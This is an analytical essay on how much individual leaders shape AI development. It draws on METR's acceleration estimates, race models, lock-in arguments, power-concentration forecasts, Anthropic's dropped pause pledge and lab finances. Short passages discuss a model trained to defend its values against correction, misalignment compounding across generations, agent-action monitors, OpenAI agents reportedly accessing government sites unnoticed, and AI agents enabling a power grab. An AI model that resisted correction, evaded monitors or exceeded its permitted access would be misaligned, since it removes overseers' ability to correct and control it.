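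A leader can also matter a great deal to a company without affecting the industry. Suppose two AI companies split a $20 billion annual market equally, and one appoints a brilliant chief executive who takes $4 billion of sales from the other. A researcher would find a large CEO effect, but customers would still spend $20 billion on AI, and the technology might develop no differently.

These comparisons can also understate a chief executive's effect. If one chief executive releases a product that every competitor rushes to match, the whole industry's results change in the same few years. Researchers subtract that change as a year or industry effect before comparing leaders, so none of it is attributed to the chief executive who started it.

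## Whether speed makes single decisions count for more

The studies of chief executives compare company results year by year, but AI development now progresses more in a year than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic recently made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier pace. Short deadlines bring the next decision sooner, which can make the previous one irrelevant, even though they are also supposed to make individuals more important.

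### How fast AI was developing in late 2026

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

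The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

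METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

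Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR also studied only one company. The tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and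 sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was.

A model from the same family therefore did the grading, and the share of tasks does not measure their importance. Claude ran none of the measured work entirely on its own. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw early signs of this.

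A lot of work could still depend on people, even given the 26 per cent and the doubled pace. If AI did half of a project's work ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Decisions that take effect before anyone responds

Courts and legislatures have not doubled their pace. Judge Lin took six months to issue her final ruling on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. At the rate METR estimates, a company makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. A developer working at double speed throughout those two years would have made four years' progress at the earlier pace.

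Outside inspectors can be late too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and in August the company had to say whether its models had crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as less than twofold. In the private version of its report, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

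In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the 16 weeks between that date and the review, the public had only Anthropic's judgement. A different chief executive could have written "roughly two" with little downside, so the person probably mattered in this decision. But nobody has shown that the different wording would have changed what Anthropic did next.

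Speed favours people who can act within hours, including chief executives and officials such as Lutnick, whose letter took Anthropic's models offline in one evening. It adds most to an individual's influence when the decision is hard to reverse, because a slow response may then come too late to undo it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

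### Small differences that grow

When AI helps to build the next AI, a company that is slightly ahead also has slightly better researchers. Suppose that a company's speed starts at one year of old-pace progress per year, and that each further year's worth of progress adds *b* to that speed. If two companies differ only in that one starts slightly ahead, then

*gap in progress after t years = initial gap × e^(bt)*

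If *b* is 0.7, an invented figure, the gap doubles each year. A company that starts one month's work ahead would be four months' work ahead after two years, measured at the old pace.

The trailing company still reaches each level of capability only one month after the leader, because by then both can do in a month what used to take four. So a growing gap in capability need not mean that rivals take longer to catch up. The leader's head start grows beyond a month only if it uses the gap for something lasting, such as buying up scarce chips.

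Differences in how models behave could grow as well. Anthropic has warned that if AI comes to build its own successors, rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, might become more frequent and less understood with each generation. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes this as part of a scenario in which only computing power limits the pace of progress. If each generation of models passes on a multiple *r* of some peculiarity, then

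*size of the peculiarity after n generations = r^n × original size*

After ten generations, the peculiarity is 2.6 times its original size if *r* is 1.1, and 11 per cent of its original size if *r* is 0.8.

Faster development fits more generations into the same number of years. A company that releases a generation every six months produces ten in five years. If it releases one every three months, it produces 20, and the peculiarity either grows to 6.7 times its original size or shrinks to about 1 per cent of it. Speed therefore enlarges differences that grow with each generation and shrinks those that fade. Persistence can't ordinarily exceed one, but it could where a small early effect grows.

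Nobody has measured *r* for any trait across generations of frontier models. It is presumably below one for faults that a company notices and corrects, but it could be above one for faults that its tests miss, particularly if older models write the training material for newer ones and judge the results. METR found that AI still contributes little on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that this kind of growth had only partly begun by late 2026. It could become much stronger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

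### Less time for each decision to matter

A decision about how a model behaves has much of its effect while people use that model. If a better model arrives after three months instead of six, from the same company or a rival, the decision affects users for half as long. But the chief executive also makes twice as many such decisions a year. One who leans towards caution every time may have as much influence over the year as before, but each decision counts for half as much, so speed makes a leader's settled habits more important than any single decision.

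Leaders in a hurry also tend to use whatever plan they already have. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army east against Russia and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men and that the existing plan had taken a year to prepare. Wilhelm had the formal authority to overrule Moltke, but he had no other timetable for the trains, so the army went west.

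Organisational research also finds that pressure can both concentrate authority and narrow choice. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), a review of the evidence, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that organisations under threat centralise control, take in less information and fall back on well-learned responses. An executive who gains authority in a crisis may therefore use it to do what almost anyone in the same job would have done. OpenAI's managers, who reportedly put the release schedule ahead of closer monitoring, may be an example.

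But someone has to choose the default beforehand. Moltke's staff had chosen the western attack years before the Kaiser needed a plan, and an AI company's safety team may choose its default test schedule long before an emergency. Speed can therefore shift influence over the emergency from the chief executive to the people who prepared for it.

Many decisions no longer reach a leader. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. A second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed around 50 to human reviewers. Görgen reports that OpenAI agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing.

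People still make most of the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that users typically decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. That division may be shifting. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

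Individuals can still matter when executives delegate decisions to AI models. The executives make fewer choices personally, but copies of one model bring roughly the same temperament to every decision, whereas human employees would bring many different ones. Whoever shapes that model's character therefore influences all of the decisions it makes, including those nobody reviews.

### Whether AI could make choices permanent

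Even a small effect of a choice can matter a great deal if it lasts for centuries. Researchers call a feature of the world locked in when it will very probably stay the same for a very long time, although *What is lock-in?* lists several competing definitions. One of them, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single decision-making body at the top of the world order whose values do not change.

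The most detailed argument that AI makes this possible is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any mental work people can. Institutions today change partly because their leaders die, successors read the founding documents differently, and staff disobey. AGI could remove each of these causes. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed statement of goals, or the AI that interprets it, exactly. Copies of that AI do not age, and they can check one another and replace any copy that has changed.

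Such an institution could still face threats from outside. But if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this is technologically feasible, not that it will happen. It also requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it.

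In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that some events this century could have effects that are both extremely long-lasting and avoidable. He is answering people who think the effects of almost every present action will eventually fade, except those that cause or prevent human extinction. He thinks lasting effects could come from AI-run institutions, medical advances that let today's powerful people live indefinitely, or technology that lets one generation choose the values of the beings that come after it.

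History gives some reason to doubt such predictions. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution typically lasts about 19 years, though its drafters usually hope it will last much longer. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century could be the most important in history, conceded in a Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and lock-in* supplied much of the missing argument a year later, but nobody has yet built an institution of the kind it describes.

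A defender can reply that old constitutions failed for reasons that AGI would remove. This reply is fair for an institution that already dominates the world, but much weaker for one company among several, because a rival can replace even a stable company whose values never change.

The effects of a decision can also disappear because different choices lead to the same outcome. Competition might force every AI company towards similar products, or people with different starting values might come to agree as they learn more. Such convergence makes individuals less important even if the result is permanent. For example, if a stable world government would have adopted the same laws whoever founded it, its founders made little difference. One person can have a lasting influence only if the outcome could have been different and then stays fixed.

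### The written principles behind a model's character

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the model should behave and what it should value. The first version, published in 2023, was a list of principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a far longer text that explains the reasons behind its guidance and relies more on the model's judgement. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, working with a handful of colleagues. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on a chain of command for deciding whose instructions come first.

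The two companies' documents are some evidence that authorship matters, since similar businesses with similar customers produced different texts. They are weaker evidence that Askell or any other individual mattered, because her replacement would probably have been someone else at Anthropic who shared many of the company's ideas about what a good model is like.

Such a text could last in several ways. The company can store it without error and reuse it for each new model, which corrects any drift in the models themselves. Claude also helps build its successors, so preferences from one version may reach the next through the training material it writes and the answers it rates highly. And Anthropic has given up its copyright in the text, so other developers can adopt it.

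But the first constitution lasted less than three years, even though the company's chief executive did not change. The 2026 text is also, by its own description, unfinished and open to revision. The old wording can be stored perfectly, but a new chief executive doesn't have to use it. If each new edition kept 80 per cent of what was distinctive in the previous one, about a third would remain after five new editions.

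Which parts survive matters as much as how much survives. Every major developer would probably want its model to be honest with customers and to refuse to help build biological weapons, so those principles are likely to last, but they depend little on who wrote them. An unusual principle depends more on its author, but a successor is also more likely to drop it. The tendency of principles to fade and of developers to converge on the same ones are both strong here.

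The principle most likely both to depend on who chooses it and to last is the one about whether a model accepts correction. Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. If the training works, later leaders can easily replace everything else in the document. A company could instead train its model to defend its present values against change. Engineers would simply retrain a weak model that did this, but if the model ran much of the company's research, this early choice could make all the others harder to reverse. A few people could plausibly make that choice differently.

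### How few people could end up in control

Some researchers worry more about who gives a model orders than about its principles. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to shoot or delay an order. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the subject on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI agents could replace these people and be far more loyal. It adds that automated AI research could give one group a decisive lead over everyone else.

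The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) tried to quantify this in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The post gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. National leaders play a part in the routes that make up most of the total. In the two likeliest, an autocratic state gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with one of the top AI companies.

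These figures assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Somebody who gives that combination a 50 per cent chance, and ignores power grabs in other circumstances, would halve them to about 12 and 4 per cent. The writer combined intuition with a simple model whose inputs were also intuitive estimates, and says the ranges are wide. The model can help identify which assumptions matter most, but it can't make them more accurate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists quite different possibilities, including one in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

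The 23 per cent figure is the chance of a situation in which agent-sensitivity would be very high because so few people would decide, not a measure of agent-sensitivity itself. *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably also means that fewer value systems shape the future.

nonplus's estimates are lower for company leaders acting alone, mainly because their own government could spot the danger and step in. But the government would have to notice in time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have concluded that, apart from one jump, its rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only with data on unreleased models, which METR saw because Anthropic gave it access.

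## How competition between developers limits any one leader

A chief executive whom nobody inside the company can overrule still has competitors. If one of them would build the same model a few weeks later, the executive's refusal to build it changes very little. Technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course, is a much stronger claim, because it implies that even all the leading developers together could change only the details.

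### The argument that the course is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, state this view bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody now decides. In their view, governments can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but will not forgo it. They apply this to AI that replaces workers outright. A tool that helps a cleaner is limited by the cleaner's time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, so they expect a country that holds back to fall behind.

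Barnett and colleagues first point to simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see something similar in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

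When two people invent something independently, the gap between them shows roughly how long the world would have waited if the first had never tried. For aluminium it was less than a year. But the gap depends on which milestone is compared. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. An aircraft with von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939, and one with Whittle's flew in May 1941. Neither inventor was indispensable to the jet engine, but their backers probably had a good deal to do with the 20 months between the flights. The manufacturer Ernst Heinkel had backed von Ohain early, while the British Air Ministry was slow to take an interest in Whittle.

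The other evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztec and Spanish populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigation, currency, street grids, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They list the wheel among the inventions that different civilisations developed independently, an example that Luke Drago could easily criticise in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although they built long, straight roads. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull carts. *No True Scotland*, an essay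 that collects such premodern cases, argues that these cases should lead people to think more technological paths are viable than they would naively assume.

### How competition selects technologies

Both sets of examples fit military–economic adaptationism, a mechanism the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015. People can adopt whatever technology they like until they have to compete for resources. If one group then gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group, even if nobody intends this result. Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that a technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition forces people to take it.

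His main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for about 200 years. Historians dispute how completely it gave them up. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan became an industrial power. Japan could keep its policy for so long because it was an island and stronger countries left it alone. Mesoamerica likewise had no neighbour with carts until the Spanish came.

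AI companies have no comparable protection. Rivals can try a company's new model the day it comes out, and customers can switch within weeks. If Dafoe is right, a chief executive's unusual choice will last months rather than centuries, unless it puts the company at little disadvantage.

Drago objects that nothing could refute this kind of determinism, because its defenders can call any technology that people adopted decisive and any that they declined unimportant. For example, Barnett and colleagues accept that the world has so far declined human cloning, but say cloning would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage. Drago's objection is fair unless defenders judge the size of the advantage beforehand. They can do this for AI, since companies already earn large revenues from it and governments already worry about its use in cyberattacks. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, also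 objects that humanity's ability to coordinate could improve, which would make past failures to restrain a technology weaker evidence.

Dafoe nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments. That was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He has noticed that scholars who study decisions close up tend to conclude that individuals matter, while those who study centuries conclude that they don't, and he thinks both can be right at the scale they study.

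### A model of the race

Dafoe's mechanism explains which technologies spread, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects people who are still building one. Several teams race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

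In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that ability matters much more than skimping on safety.

Suppose that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Then *n* identical teams each win with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team also runs a little more risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

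*se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

When *µ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for these cases and for a *µ* of 2, with enmity still at 1.

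| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to reduce its precautions if the second team is close. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and ability counts for a lot. Only weak teams then reduce their precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against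 many others. When the weight given to ability, *µ*, is 10, the risk of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

Every team in the published model has the same preferences, but it is easy to add an unusual leader. In the two-team race with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, one team could have a leader who always takes complete precautions. If the other team behaves as before, the careful team wins only one race in eight, so the chance of disaster falls only to 44 per cent. A leader who took no precautions would raise it to 94 per cent. In a five-team race, the careful leader almost never wins, and the risk stays at 80 per cent.

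The result changes if the rival knows that the leader is careful and believes that the policy will last. The rival can then win while taking fewer risks, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. Four rivals would still have to race one another, so the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent. In this model, one leader's caution has a large effect only if there are very few competitors and they believe it will last.

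The model assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release many AI systems and can learn from accidents. The model's percentages help show the direction of an effect, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Real developers are closest to the last row of the table, because they can all see each other's test scores. The company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. On April 30, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave a score of 60 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 57 to the best models from Google and Anthropic, and 54 to the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

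OpenAI had lost first place by the time the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro later in the year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 58 on the index, Kimi scored 55, and the main models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53. Scores from the two dates are probably not comparable, since newer models are unlikely to do worse on the same tests.

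These gaps in points can be converted only roughly into months. The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. If the six points between GPT-5.5 and the best open models in April represented about four months, the three points between OpenAI and its American rivals represented about two. This estimate is crude because it mixes two different indexes and leaves out unreleased models.

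The measured lead over open-weight models depends on what the tests cover. Epoch AI's four-month average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures overall capability. The gap may be somewhat wider in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

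The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case scores on those tests understate the lead.

Leads can also shrink faster than executives expect. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Amodei thought China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the release cut the overall gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Amodei was speaking only about cyberattacks, so this doesn't refute him, but a chief executive who had planned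 a pause around the older figures would have had less time than expected.

### What a leader can delay by stopping alone

If rivals carry on at their usual speed, then

*delay to the frontier = the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter*

If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for two weeks, it is still in front when it resumes, and every later advance comes two weeks late. If it stops for a year, the next company catches up after two months and continues from there, so the pause delays the frontier by only two months. A pause by the second-place company alone does not delay the frontier. Musk could have ordered his AI division to stop training for six months, but the division topped neither set of scores, so the halt would probably not have delayed the most capable models by even a week.

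Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 that year. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the public's first good chatbot by about half a year, but Anthropic could not stop a competitor from releasing one.

The rule can understate the delay when followers depend on the leader. They can read its research, hire its engineers or train their own models on its model's answers. Once they have caught up with a leader that has stopped, there is nobody left to copy and they slow down. If copying accounts for a share *k* of their speed, then

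*delay after t months of pause = lead + k × (t − lead)*

This holds once the pause has lasted longer than the lead. With a lead of two months and a *k* of one half, a year's pause delays the frontier by seven months instead of two. Nobody has measured *k*. It may be substantial for some open-weight developers, but the bound depends on the nearest follower. The leading American companies follow one another closely, and *k* is probably small for them because they do a great deal of their own research.

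Rivals might also stop if the leader's reasons for pausing frighten them, which would lengthen the delay. Or the pause could free customers, chips and disappointed engineers for rivals, who would then speed up, making the delay shorter than the lead.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

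The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives competition as the reason. It argues that the danger to society depends on several developers. If a careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

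Anthropic retained two narrower promises, which were still in the July 2026 version of its policy. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own models until it matches them. The first promise therefore limits any delay to the period when Anthropic can achieve something by stopping alone.

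The decision is good evidence that competition constrains leaders, because the people who made it had founded the company out of concern about AI's dangers. Hassabis had recently expressed similar doubts that one company could slow down alone. If the heads of two rival companies reason alike, replacing either with a colleague would probably not have kept the promise in place.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to a forecast. Its announcement also gave other reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without government help (Anthropic, 2026). It had introduced an earlier and easier set of safeguards alone, at a reasonable cost. A company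 that would rather not stop also has a motive to blame its competitors. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so a handful of people could have kept the promise at least until doing so became expensive.

### Where competition leaves room

Competition may determine whether AI arrives, and roughly when, without determining what it is like. Barnett and colleagues concede part of this. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job about as cheaply, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a chief executive is free to choose between two designs that customers like about equally. For example, how a model refuses a request, or which outsiders may inspect it, seldom decides who wins a market. This argument fails for safeguards that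 slow development substantially, because a close rival would take advantage of the delay.

Drago is more hopeful and thinks developers could build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, because people will pay for tools that keep them employed. He cites renewable energy as a precedent, since it became competitive after years of investment, despite the fossil fuel industry's predictions. But that took subsidies and a great deal of capital, so it is a better precedent for governments than for a chief executive acting alone.

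Another reply is that simultaneous invention needs many inventors, and AI has few. Hall worked out his aluminium process in a woodshed, whereas training a frontier model takes data centres worth billions of dollars. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. The small number makes little difference if one leader stops alone, since one close rival is enough to keep the delay short. It matters more if all four stop together. Progress at the frontier would then depend on the open-weight developers catching up, which on the estimates above would take three to seven months instead of about two. Four chief executives are few enough to negotiate a joint stop, though antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

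Some of the people whom competition now constrains also helped create it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to compete with it. In the race model with *µ* and *e* at 1 and no information, a single team takes complete precautions. A second team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50 per cent, a third to 67, a fourth to 75 and a fifth to 80. The founders of the second company therefore add ten times as much risk as the founders of the fifth, and no later leader can undo that by being careful.

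Drago lists three choices that started the present race. Google published its design for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. And OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He believes these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, which seems like an overestimate. Dafoe pointed out to 80,000 Hours that some of the main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and that once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can try them. Other people would probably have made the same advances within years. But even two or three years is far longer than the couple of months by which a leading company can now delay its rivals, so the founders probably had more influence over timing before the race than since.

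The remaining counterargument is that a leader can change what rivals compete on. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good safety practice and others copy it because their staff, customers or governments come to expect it. In the race model's two-team case, a careful leader similarly made the rival much safer. But the rival had to believe the caution would last, and a promise that a board can withdraw after 29 months gives competitors little reason to relax.

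Anthropic's own assessment is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. The hoped-for agreement about when AI becomes dangerous did not emerge, and neither did federal action.

Other developers did copy Anthropic, but some safety frameworks would probably have appeared anyway, because the British government was also asking the leading companies to publish safety policies before its international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Most of what spread was also easy to adopt. Writing down how a company will assess its models doesn't delay them, whereas a promise to pause might one day have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier. Anthropic's 2026 policy limits its own copying of rivals in the same way. If a competitor introduces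 a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily hold back a model in the meantime.

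## How investors, staff and suppliers limit executives

Even without close rivals, an AI chief executive would need other people's money, chips and labour. Investors can refuse to buy more shares, suppliers can withhold computing power, and researchers can leave, even if they have no vote on the board. In November 2023, pressure from investors and staff helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, which the board had the legal right to make.

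### Money from outside

An AI company has to pay for chips and data centres before it knows whether the resulting model will sell. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that OpenAI took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $5.7 billion and spent $8.6 billion on research alone, according to 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. By December OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash during the year than it received, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

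Anthropic is less dependent on new money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its operations produced $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, not counting spending on equipment. It then raised about $118 billion by going public and selling shares privately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13bn | $4.6bn |
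| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5bn | $567m |
| Large fundraising in 2026 | $122bn in March, at a valuation of $852bn | $118bn in November, at a valuation of $1.5tn |
| Computing commitments | $665bn up to 2030 | At least $518bn over a decade |

Investors pay these prices because they expect growth, and the companies have planned their spending around it too. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027, from $35 billion to $105 billion, and that it will still spend $40 billion more than it takes in. Those figures imply spending of about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would be $75 billion. OpenAI would save something by serving fewer customers. In early 2026 each dollar of revenue cost it about 61 cents to deliver, and at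 that rate the shortfall would be about $54 billion, but it would save nothing on computing it has already promised to pay for.

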